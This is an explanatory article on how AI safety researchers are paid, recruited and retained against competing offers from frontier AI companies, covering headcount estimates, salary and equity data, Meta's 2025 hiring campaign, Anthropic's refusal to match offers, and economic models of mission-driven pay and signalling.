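# Recruiting and retaining AI safety researchers who hold competing outside offers

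## Who employs AI safety researchers, and who bids against them

AI safety researchers are people whose main job is to understand, measure or reduce the risks of AI systems, whoever employs them. Some study what happens inside neural networks, and others test whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. People with the technical skills for this work can usually find a better-paid job, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems want the same skills. To hire or keep them, an employer has to offer some mixture of pay, shares, working conditions and a purpose they care about.

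Labour economists know the problem from charities, hospitals and schools, whose staff often accept less than they could earn elsewhere. In AI safety the sums are much larger. Unusually, a company founded for the sake of safety is now among the highest payers in the industry.

### The employers

Frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, run their own safety teams. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nonprofit groups do similar research without building frontier models. Redwood Research works on ways to use a model safely even if its developers cannot trust it, while METR and Apollo Research test other organisations' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Since 2023, governments have also set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The rest of the researchers work at universities, mostly in small groups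 around one professor. Nonprofits, governments and universities generally pay much less than the companies.

A mission-driven employer recruits partly on a stated purpose other than profit, and researchers who want to work for one can choose a business as well as a charity. Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October ahead of a stock-market listing. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the public purpose written into its charter, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

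Nobody keeps an official count of people working on AI safety. The broadest recent estimate, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom some 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. It was made by searching the web for organisations (70 technical, 45 non-technical) and using each one's website to estimate how many of its staff work on safety. An earlier version put the 2022 totals at 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

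That leaves a lot of room for error in both directions. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 people, thought 18 was closer. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work addressed the risks in question. The list omits people who do safety research in ordinary computer science departments, or in Chinese institutes that the search missed.

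The figures for frontier companies matter most here, but they are the least reliable. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 20 governance staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, for a total of 110 people, or a tenth of the field. Six months later, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, she estimated that roughly 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, eight times the earlier figure for that company. Hiring can hardly explain such a large difference in half a year, and Mentat says the count has no clear definition of safety work, so most of the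 difference probably comes from who counts as a safety researcher. Replacing the older figure with Olson's would bring the field to nearly 1,400 people, more than a quarter of them inside frontier companies.

### Why the skills transfer

Apart from asking for some knowledge of safety research, a job advertisement for a safety researcher could list the same qualifications as one for a researcher who works on making models more capable. For a research post in alignment (the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems do what people intend), Anthropic asks for "some familiarity" with technical AI safety research. It prefers candidates who have published in machine learning, worked with large language models and reinforcement learning, and used Kubernetes, the software that spreads computing jobs over many machines.

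Another Anthropic advertisement combines the two kinds of work. The strongest candidates would have experience of finetuning (further training of a finished model for some purpose), a background in alignment research and knowledge of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that technique, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second would score highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop the technique in 2017, and five years later it helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Anthropic advertised both jobs at the same base salary, $315,000 to $340,000.

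This is why most experienced technical researchers in the field have an outside offer or could get one. The term means the best job a researcher could take instead of their current or proposed one. If an evaluator at a nonprofit could join a model-training team for $450,000, that job is her outside offer even if she has never applied for it.

The argument applies to only part of the field. Most of the 500 people on the policy side have no comparable bidder, and the same is probably true of those who work on abstract theory. Newcomers compete with one another for scarce places. Many of the fellowships that train people for the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, some 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish them in 2026, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Employers can therefore be selective about beginners and still struggle to keep someone with five years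 of experimental experience. Job advertisements are also indirect evidence, because they show what employers ask for but not how many safety researchers have a rival offer at any given moment.

### What frontier companies pay

A pay package at a frontier company has two main parts, base salary and equity. Base salary is cash paid at a fixed yearly rate. Equity is a stake in the company, either as shares or as options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. Equity usually vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages. If a researcher joins with $800,000 of shares that vest in equal parts over four years and leaves after one year, she keeps $200,000 worth and loses the unvested $600,000.

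Almost all the public figures are for base salary, and Anthropic's are the most complete. A 2024 copy of its advertisement for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* gave a range of $280,000 to $600,000. By January 2026 the range was the $315,000 to $340,000 already mentioned. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), posted in March, lists $350,000 to $500,000. The minimum in San Francisco has risen by a quarter in about two years. The maximum has varied too much to show a trend, perhaps because some versions covered several levels of seniority and others only one. For a research post in London, Anthropic offers £250,000 to £270,000.

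Visa filings are a second source on pay. An American employer that sponsors a foreign specialist for an H-1B work visa must tell the Department of Labor what base wage it will pay. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026) tabulates Anthropic's filings for 2025. For 223 positions with the title "member of technical staff", the median was $315,000 and the maximum $600,000. For 63 research engineers, the median was $215,000 and the maximum $690,000. The research engineers' median is well below the minimum salary in every one of the alignment advertisements, so either the filings include many junior people or alignment posts pay better than most research engineering jobs.

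Infobae, relaying a Business Insider analysis, reported higher base salaries, of up to $1.38 million, for members of technical staff. That maximum is a poor guide to what a safety researcher earns. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (2026) points out that only two roles had base salaries above $1 million, in a half-year with roughly 80 certified positions, and that the job title is so broad that the two could be star researchers or senior executives. In the same analysis, the highest base salary for staff with reinforcement learning researcher in their title was $500,000, which matches the top of the range in the March advertisement.

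Anthropic's base pay compares well with its rivals'. In July 2025, *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) reported maximum filed salaries of $690,000 at Anthropic and $530,000 at OpenAI, while software engineers at lesser-known billion-dollar startups commonly earned about $250,000. Comparing maximums is unreliable because one unusual hire can set them. Both companies have since competed harder for staff. Business Today (2026) reported that certified visa applications for the second quarter of the fiscal year rose in a year from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut theirs.

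Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that competition for qualified staff was "exceptionally intense", according to The Free Press Journal, which also reports base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for its staff software engineers, a senior grade. Anthropic can afford these salaries. Zvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, that the company took in more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the year to September 2026. If all of its roughly 5,300 employees drew a base of $500,000, salaries would total about $2.7 billion, or less than 8% of revenue of $35 billion. The main strain on the budget is computing power, which cost Anthropic $7.3 billion in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion. A charity that lives on grants has far less revenue per employee, and a few salaries at frontier rates could use up its income for the year.

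None of these figures include equity, which can be worth more than the salary. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the outstanding options held by Anthropic's staff and others in June 2026 carried a paper gain of $98.2 billion. Two offers with the same base salary may therefore differ greatly in total value, and a researcher comparing them has to guess what a company's shares will be worth in some years.

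### From small community to bidding war

Before about 2020, employers of AI safety researchers rarely faced the question of matching industry pay. Only 13 of the 70 technical groups and individual researchers on the 2025 list have founding dates before 2020. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California (2000) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005), relied on donations and grants and paid less than industry did for similar ability. The small safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI were the exceptions. People in the field knew one another, and many had come to it through the same books and blogs.

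In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-conscious company. Most of the $580 million it raised in an early funding round came from people in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. These backers were paying for safety research. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed how much money language models could make, the companies that had been the field's best-funded employers became competitors in a very large industry, and their safety teams' salaries rose with the industry's.

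In 2010, researchers had to give up money to work on AI safety, so the head of a small institute funded by donations would seldom have worried that recruits were motivated mainly by pay. In 2026, they can work on it at a company where base salary alone exceeds what most of the technology industry pays. Infobae, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now fears that some recent recruits came mainly for the money.

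### Putting a price on commitment

Whether Amodei is right about his recruits depends on the pay they would accept, which payslips and job titles don't record. Economists call the lowest pay at which a person would accept a given job their reservation wage. Suppose the nonprofit evaluator's current job and the one offering her $450,000 are alike in hours, colleagues and location. She believes in what the nonprofit does and would work there for $300,000 but no less, so $300,000 is her reservation wage for that job.

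Her reservation wage is $150,000 below her outside offer. That gap measures her mission commitment, which is the yearly pay she would give up to advance this employer's purpose. Mission commitment depends on both the person and the employer. She might give up $150,000 to work for an organisation that tests models, but nothing to work for one that lobbies about them.

If the nonprofit pays her $320,000, her labour donation (the pay she gives up by choosing the mission-driven job over the better-paid one) is $130,000. Her commitment is $20,000 more than that, because she would have taken the job for $300,000. The gap can be much larger. If a frontier company hired her onto its own safety team at $450,000, her labour donation would fall to zero, though she might care about the work just as much as before.

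Suppose the frontier company raises its bid for her to $500,000. Her commitment has not changed, so her reservation wage at the nonprofit rises to $350,000, and she will leave if her pay stays at $320,000. Her manager can respond with a counteroffer, a raise meant to keep someone who has an outside offer. An extra $30,000 a year would be just enough.

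## How a researcher weighs an outside offer, and whether the employer should match it

So far, the nonprofit evaluator has been choosing between two jobs that differ only in pay and purpose. Real offers differ in other ways too. A frontier company can give her far more computing power than a nonprofit can, but it may also decide what she works on. She will stay in her present job if

pay + mission + colleagues + computing power + freedom of research ≥ outside offer

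where every term is in dollars a year. The four terms after pay are comparisons with the rival job, so any of them can be negative. The size of the mission term depends on who is bidding. A researcher on Anthropic's safety team who gets an offer from Google DeepMind's safety team could go on doing much the same work there, so she might move for a small raise even if she cares deeply about safety.

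Suppose the evaluator earns $320,000 and values the mission at $150,000, her colleagues at $20,000 and her freedom to choose projects at $30,000. The frontier company would give her much more computing power, which she values at $40,000, so that amount is subtracted. Her present job is then worth $480,000 to her, more than an offer of $450,000 but less than one of $500,000. The nonprofit could match the larger offer with a $20,000 raise, or with enough extra computing power to halve her disadvantage. The value of the outside offer includes any shares, and any unvested equity she would lose by leaving adds to the value of her present job.

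### What researchers say they want

Most of the evidence on how researchers weigh outside offers comes second-hand, from executives, recruiters and journalists, and concerns AI researchers and engineers in general. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, published in August 2026, lists computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to work in one's own way among the things researchers consider. It adds that status and ideology matter as much as money because many researchers believe they are reshaping the world economy, and that some want to secure shares before a stock-market listing. Anthropic told Mint in 2025 that people joined for its commitment to safety, the quality of its research and its team. Axios' *Scoop* reports that one applicant to the company wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they wanted to do the most good but would not be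 happy if the shares became worthless.

Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when pay packages are not hugely different. TechRepublic makes the same point about younger researchers, many of whom entered the field before it was profitable. We would expect this from the inequality, since a researcher who values the mission at $150,000 a year could choose a $450,000 offer over one of $500,000, but not over one of $4.5 million. Shamos also thought that people want to work wherever the best current model is. If so, some of what looks like attachment to a mission will fade when a rival releases a better model.

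Employers can try to improve terms other than pay, such as culture. Amodei said in February 2026 that he spends a third or perhaps 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

### How a shared mission changes pay

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) gives the standard economic account of such workers. The model has one employer, one worker and a project that can succeed or fail. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, and this effort reduces her payoff by *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and gives the worker a bonus *b* and a satisfaction θ, which is zero if she does not care about the mission. She also gets a small fixed wage whatever happens.

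The worker does best by setting her effort at *b* + θ, her bonus for success plus the dollar value of the satisfaction she gets from it, so a dollar's worth of satisfaction motivates her as much as a dollar of bonus. The employer knows this and sets the bonus below π, the value of success to the employer. If the worker has no good alternative, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if she values success more than the employer does.

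In an invented example, success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and the cost of effort is measured in millions of dollars. A worker who values the mission at $200,000 gets a bonus of $200,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, while a worker who is indifferent to it gets a bonus of $300,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. The committed worker is cheaper and more productive, which is why Besley and Ghatak argue that employers gain by finding people who share their purpose.

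A good outside offer changes the result. The employer must now raise the bonus until the worker is as well off as she would be elsewhere, which gives

*b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ

where *u* is the value of the other job to her after the cost of effort, and *w* is her fixed wage. If *u* exceeds *w* by $125,000, the committed worker's bonus rises to $300,000 and the indifferent worker's to $500,000. The employer saves the full $200,000 that the mission is worth to the committed worker, but has to pay her half as much again as before. A mission-driven employer in a rich industry can therefore pay very well while still paying less than it would have to without the mission.

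Besley and Ghatak cite evidence from American hospitals, where for-profits rely more than nonprofits on performance bonuses for managers. As managed care spread and competition increased, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. Besley and Ghatak attribute this change to the better alternatives open to those managers, but other explanations would also fit, such as boards copying their competitors.

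The model assumes that employers can see exactly how much each worker cares about the mission and can tell whether a project has succeeded. Neither assumption fits AI safety well. A safety team may work for years on a danger that never appears, without anyone knowing whether its work was the reason. The effect of the outside offer carries over best, because it depends only on the worker being able to leave.

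### Raids and counteroffers

In *Raids and Offer-Matching* (1984, published in revised form in 1986), Lazear models the competition for a worker as an auction between her current employer and a rival. The current employer announces a wage, the rival may "raid" by bidding more, and the two raise their bids until one drops out. The worker's general skill is worth the same to both, but she may be worth more or less to her current employer depending on how well her other skills and habits suit that job.

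Suppose a researcher's general skill is worth $5 million a year, and her employer and a rival each know what she is worth to them. If she is worth $5.5 million to her employer, the rival stops bidding at $5 million and she stays at that wage. If she is worth only $4.5 million to her employer, it stops bidding there and she leaves. In both cases she works where she is most productive, and her employer is right to match every bid up to what she is worth to it.

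Lazear's more surprising result is that an employer should match an outside offer even when it does not know what its own worker is worth. A sensible rival bids only after learning that a worker is underpaid, so the bid is evidence of her ability. For the same reason, workers who get no offers look worse than they did before, an effect Lazear calls stigma. Stigma is strongest where outsiders can see people's work, as they can with academics who publish. AI researchers who publish are in a similar position, though much of the work inside frontier companies is secret.

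Postel-Vinay and Robin (2004), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, agree that matching is the best response once an offer has arrived. But employees who know that offers lead to raises will search harder for them, which is costly for the employer. A firm might therefore do better by committing in advance never to match. That commitment is hard to keep when a valued researcher has an offer from a rival. Announcing the rule to all staff helps, because they would notice an exception.

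In *To match or not to match?*, Postel-Vinay and Robin considered which firms would gain from a rule against matching outside offers. They thought it plausible that highly productive firms match and have the "good" jobs, while less productive firms refuse and have the "bad" ones. Anthropic does not fit this pattern, since it refuses to match but is among the best payers in its industry.

### What matching costs

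Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each earn $1 million a year, and a rival offers ten of them $3 million. Seven of the ten would stay anyway and three would leave, but the company can't tell which are which. Matching all ten offers would cost an extra $20 million a year, of which $14 million would go to people who would have stayed. That comes to about $6.7 million a year for each of the three people the company would otherwise have lost.

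| Response | Extra cost per year | Extra people kept | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match only the three who would leave | $6m | 3 | $2m |
| Match all ten | $20m | 3 | $6.7m |
| Match fifteen, after five more people collect offers | $30m | 3 | $10m |
| Raise all 100 to $3m | $200m | 3 | $66.7m |

The third row adds the incentive that Postel-Vinay and Robin describe. Five researchers who had not planned to leave see their colleagues' raises and get outside offers of their own, which the employer then has to match as well. The last row shows the cost of matching the offers while still paying all 100 researchers equally.

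Matching all ten offers makes sense only if each of the three people who would otherwise leave is worth at least $6.7 million a year more to the company than the person it could hire for $1 million instead. That threshold is the raise divided by the share of people with offers who would really leave. If eight of the ten would leave, it falls to $2.5 million. Matching is a worse bargain for an employer with strongly committed staff, because more of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Such an employer can therefore have a financial reason to refuse as well as a principled one, while an employer with less committed staff might be right to match.

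### Meta's campaign in 2025

In mid-2025, Meta tried to hire a team from its competitors for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached many of the candidates himself. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that Meta had about $10 billion to spend on talent and went after half of his direct reports, and that Zuckerberg delivered home-made soup to researchers he wanted to hire (Fortune, December 2025).

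The largest signing bonuses were reportedly $100 million, but the figure is disputed. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making large offers. It also reports that a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of compensation. The distinction matters to a researcher weighing an offer, since $100 million on signing is worth far more than the same amount in shares over several years. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) mentions a reported package of more than $200 million for one researcher who had worked at Apple.

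OpenAI lost eight people in two weeks, according to Entrepreneur's *'I'll Fight to Keep Every One of You'*. They included Trapit Bansal and three people who had helped to open OpenAI's Zurich office (Ngo, 2025, *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'*). On 28 June, Chen wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that he, Altman and other leaders were working around the clock to talk to people with offers. They were also "recalibrating comp" and looking for "creative ways to recognize and reward top talent", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI reportedly 'recalibrating' compensation in response to Meta hires*. Chen told staff that there were limits to what he would do, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, but OpenAI had plainly decided to compete on pay. Altman was publicly dismissive,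 saying that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted.

Anthropic decided not to change its pay principles in response to individual outside offers. Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July that he had announced this in a message to the whole company (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). The company assigns each recruit a level, which determines pay, and does not negotiate over the level.

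Amodei's main reason for refusing to match Meta's offers was fairness. He argued that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard" and hits someone's name, that person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He thought such recruiting could seriously hurt a company only if it panicked and treated people unfairly in response. He also doubted that Meta would get what it was paying for, because the people who accepted might not be those who cared most about the work. He said that refusing had been "a unifying moment for the company".

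Amodei said that many of his staff had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Few departures were known. Mint named two, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had both previously spent several years at Meta. Colleagues and familiarity may have drawn them to Meta, so that less money was needed to persuade them.

It is hard to tell how much refusing to match offers helped Anthropic keep its researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows how many offers Meta made at Anthropic, or how large they were, so eight departures from OpenAI and two from Anthropic do not give comparable rates. Amodei also had an incentive to describe his staff as loyal. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) set his remarks beside figures showing better retention at Anthropic than at its rivals, but the venture firm SignalFire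 had published those figures in May, before Meta's campaign. Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, and the company was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, so a researcher could have stayed for the shares alone.

The campaign also mainly targeted people who could make Meta's models more capable. Safety researchers may now face similar pressure. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* (March 2026), the technology chief of a software firm listed them among the three most aggressively recruited groups, but he gave no numbers.

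### The case for matching

Amodei's fairness argument is weakest where it assumes that Meta chose names at random, as if throwing darts. If it did, an offer would be no evidence of a researcher's ability, and matching it would reward luck. In Lazear's model, rivals choose people they know to be underpaid, so an employer that refuses to match loses its best researchers first, and the colleagues who received no offer are probably not quite as good. Meta knew a good deal about its targets, since many had published influential work and some had worked there before. Its choices were surely better than random, though nothing suggests they were accurate enough to justify paying one person ten times as much as another.

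Matching can also make financial sense. Mann, although he works for the company that refused, called packages of this size quite cheap compared with the value a business can create. A researcher who cut Anthropic's $7.3 billion computing bill by 1% would save it $73 million a year, more than ten times the cost per extra person in the invented example. Another argument is that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the person, which makes a high salary partly insurance against that loss.

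Both arguments apply better to people who train models than to safety researchers. Finding a flaw in a model may prevent a disaster, but it rarely saves an amount that a finance department can identify, and it may delay a profitable release. A company that matched offers strictly by commercial value would tend to keep the people who train models and lose the safety researchers. Seerning also thinks that the premium goes to whatever skill is scarcest at the moment, and will fall when another skill becomes scarcer or when the big technology companies run short of cash. An employer that has matched the premium may still be paying the higher salaries after it falls.

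Refusing to match an outside offer is also risky for a small company, as the case of Thinking Machines Lab suggests. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, co-founded the startup in early 2025 and turned down Meta's offer to buy it for about $1 billion. Meta then recruited its founding staff one by one. Clubic's *Cette startup éminente a dit non au rachat de Meta* reports that five had gone to Meta by April 2026, including Andrew Tulloch, whose package was an estimated $1.5 billion over six years. That is more than Meta had offered for the whole company, and no startup of its size could have matched it in cash. Three others, including Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

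### The bidding since 2025

OpenAI's pay increases went far beyond a few counteroffers. The company gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. The average covers managers and operations staff as well as researchers, and it doesn't show how much of the money went to people with outside offers.

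Anthropic still makes candidates a single offer that they cannot negotiate, a source told Axios in August 2026. Cheremukhin and Restrepo-Echavarria (2021) show in *Wage Setting Under Targeted Search* that firms with fixed pay and firms that bargain can coexist in the same labour market. Anthropic's level of pay has changed, however. By the time Amodei was worrying that recruits came for the money, the company was reportedly paying more than any other AI laboratory, including OpenAI, as The Next Web noted. Although the rule forbids a special raise for one researcher, the company can still raise pay for everyone at her level. Doing so removes the reward for collecting offers and keeps colleagues' pay equal, but only a company with very large revenues can afford it.

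Senior researchers have continued to change employers. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines that summer and joined OpenAI within days. Several of the researchers Meta had hired with large offers also left for OpenAI. 宁明亮Seerning cites one count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. Large offers evidently brought people to Meta but did not keep them there, though the count does not show how many of those who left had been hired in the 2025 campaign.

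Stories of even larger offers circulated in late November. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) relayed investor Jason Calacanis's claim on the All-In podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. The headline names Anthropic as the bidder. The claim is unconfirmed, and $10 million a year for a new graduate would be hard to reconcile with level-based pay unless the shares had risen enormously since the company set the grant.

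## Why the standard signalling model fails for mission-driven employers

An applicant who cares about safety and one who wants the shares can give an interviewer the same reasons for applying. Economists call such answers cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when they are false as when they are true. They usually advise employers to look at what applicants give up instead. A researcher who accepts $1 million a year when she could earn $1.5 million elsewhere has apparently shown that she values the job for something besides money, so an employer that wants committed people might hold down pay to find them.

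This reasoning comes from a model of education, and it relies on conditions that mission-driven employers often can't meet.

### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before it knows what the worker is worth. The employer can see facts the applicant cannot change, which Spence called indices, such as her age. It can also see things she has chosen to do. A signal is a costly act by which a person reveals a trait that others cannot observe directly, and Spence's main example was education.

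In Spence's numerical example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. Education adds nothing to their productivity, but able people find it easier, so an amount *y* costs them *y*/2 and costs less able people *y*, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* of education is able, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Since pay rises only at *y*\*, each worker gets either no education or exactly *y*\*.

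The less able do without education if

1 > 2 − *y*\*

and the able get it if

2 − *y*\*/2 > 1

Both inequalities hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, an able worker who gets the education ends up with 1.25 after costs, more than the 1 she would get without it. A less able worker would end up with only 0.5 if he got the education, so he does not. Each group behaves as the employer expected, so the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines in its glossary as one where different types of people choose from sets of signals that do not overlap.

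A signal separates people who have a trait from people who don't only if it is easier to acquire for those who have it. Economists call this the single-crossing condition. When the trait is ability and the signal is education, able people need a smaller raise to make up for more education. On a graph of education against wages, the curve joining the combinations they find equally good is therefore flatter, and it crosses a less able person's curve only once. If education were equally hard for both types, they would respond to the employer's offer in the same way, and the employer could not tell them apart.

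Even when the condition holds, everyone may choose the same signal, an outcome called pooling. Suppose half of all workers are able, so the average worker is worth 1.5. If the employer pays 1.5 to people without education and requires more than 1 unit of it before paying 2, nobody will get it. If the employer instead pays 1 to people without education and 1.5 to people with it, everyone will get it as long as the requirement is below 0.5. The employer then can't use education to identify able workers, but any worker who skips it will be worse off.

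An employer can also move first by screening, which means setting a condition that leads people with different hidden traits to choose differently. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the work behind that year's economics prize, illustrates screening with insurance. A company that cannot tell who is likely to have an accident can offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one. High-risk customers reveal themselves by choosing full cover. An employer can screen candidates in the same way by posting a low salary, and a candidate who accepts it sends a signal.

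One advantage of forgone pay over education in Spence's model is that the employer keeps the money a researcher gives up, whereas able workers spend effort on useless education. With half of all workers able and *y*\* at 1.5, that wasted effort leaves both groups worse off than if nobody had signalled and the employer had paid everyone 1.5.

In Spence's model, the employer finds out after hiring what each worker is worth and drops any belief that turns out to be wrong. A manager can see within months whether a researcher runs good experiments, but may not learn whether she is committed until a rival makes her a large offer, which for many people never happens. An employer can therefore be wrong for years about what commitment looks like.

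### Two hidden traits

If every candidate had the same outside offer, Spence's reasoning would carry over easily from ability to commitment. A committed candidate, who values the mission at *m* per year, accepts the mission-driven employer's pay *w* if *w* + *m* is at least the outside offer *v*. An uncommitted candidate refuses if *w* is less than *v*. Any pay from *v* − *m* up to just below *v* therefore separates the two groups.

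But employers also want able people, who have better outside offers. Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, point out that motivation, unlike ability, affects a worker's willingness to take the job as well as her productivity.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 20 are able and have outside offers of $1.5 million a year, and the other 80 are less able and could earn $0.2 million elsewhere. A quarter of each group is committed and values the mission at $0.6 million a year, while the rest place no value on it. An able candidate's reservation wage is therefore $0.9 million if committed and $1.5 million if not. A less able candidate would accept $0.2 million if uncommitted and would work for nothing if committed.

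| Pay | Who accepts | Committed | Able and committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3m | 80 less able | 20 of 80 (25%) | none |
| $1m | 80 less able, 5 able | 25 of 85 (29%) | 5 of 85 (6%) |
| $1m, verified $1.5m offer required | 5 able | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| $1.6m | all 100 | 25 of 100 (25%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

If the job pays $0.3 million, the people who accept are no more committed than the whole pool, and none of them is able. At $1 million, the five ideal candidates join, but they are hard to find among 80 others. The employer can identify them by their acceptance at that pay only if it restricts the job to people with a verified offer of $1.5 million. At $1.6 million, everyone accepts, so the employer learns nothing from acceptance. If it also required a verified outside offer, it would be left with 20 able people, of whom only a quarter are committed.

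Accepting a salary of *w* shows only that *v* − *m*, the value of a candidate's outside option minus the value she places on the mission, is no greater than *w*. The employer wants both *v* and *m* to be high, but the difference can be small either because she cares a great deal about the mission or because nobody else wants to hire her. Single crossing fails across the pool, since a low salary is a smaller sacrifice for a less able person who doesn't care about the mission than for an able person who does.

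Spence allowed for this problem in a footnote, noting that the cost of a signal may depend on one kind of ability and not another, so that it works for some jobs and fails for others. The usual fix is to add another signal. The textbook chapter *Signalling* uses the sale of new shares to show that a person with two hidden characteristics needs two signals to reveal them. In the invented pool, getting a $1.5 million offer signals ability, and turning it down for $1 million signals commitment. The standard model still works if the employer can observe both signals.

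### When there is no better offer

Employers often see that a researcher accepted their job without seeing what other offers the researcher had. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), note the same difficulty with volunteering, which can be a sign that a person's time is worth little.

*Why paying less (sometimes) buys you more*, a forum post, argues that applying for a badly paid job is a credible signal of caring about the work. Its main example is American public defenders, who earn about $61,000 a year, compared with about $120,000 for lawyers in general. A commenter objected that such jobs attract both people who gave up something better and people who had no serious alternative. The author replied that a lawyer who could earn only $61,000 could do so elsewhere with less work and stress. This is a good defence of the signal, because it shows that even someone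 without a better-paid offer makes a sacrifice by taking the job.

The standard signalling model fits AI safety poorly, at least for newcomers, who compete so hard for places that a junior safety job looks more like a prize than a hardship.

An employer that asked for proof of an outside offer would lump good researchers who never looked for another job in with people who couldn't get one, and candidates would start collecting offers to show. Testing ability directly avoids this, but the test has to be very accurate. Suppose it passes every able candidate in the invented pool and wrongly passes one in ten of the others. At $1 million, 13 people would pass and accept, but only five of them would be able and committed. Low pay makes the test's errors more serious because it drives away 15 able candidates and none of the less able ones.

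### When the candidate is rich

Two able researchers each take a job paying $1 million a year instead of $1.5 million. One has no savings, and the other has $20 million from a previous employer's shares. Economists often measure the value of money by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. If we count savings plus a year's pay, the first researcher loses ln(1.5/1) ≈ 0.41 and the second loses ln(21.5/21) ≈ 0.024, about a seventeenth as much, so the second might accept the lower pay for a reason as minor as a shorter commute.

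Wealth is another hidden trait that makes it easier to signal commitment by taking a pay cut. This matters in this labour market because a researcher who leaves a frontier company for a nonprofit may already own shares worth millions, while an equally committed colleague with debts and children may be unable to afford the same pay cut.

Spence's account of indices suggests a remedy. In his model, an employer that can tell two groups of applicants apart can set a different threshold for each. He used this to show how women might have to get more education than equally able men to earn the same wage, which is unfair. Separate thresholds make more sense where one group really can send the signal more easily than the other, so an employer could expect a larger sacrifice from a candidate who made a fortune at her last company. It would need to know roughly how rich she was, and since a recruiter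 can't easily ask, it might have to estimate this from her career history.

If the employer mainly wants to know who will stay when a rival bids, there is also a case for ignoring wealth and measuring a researcher's sacrifice only in dollars. A researcher who would barely mind giving up $0.5 million a year is as hard to bid away as one who would mind a great deal. The argument is weaker if the employer wants commitment because committed people take care over work that nobody checks, since a rich researcher's sacrifice is little evidence of that kind of commitment.

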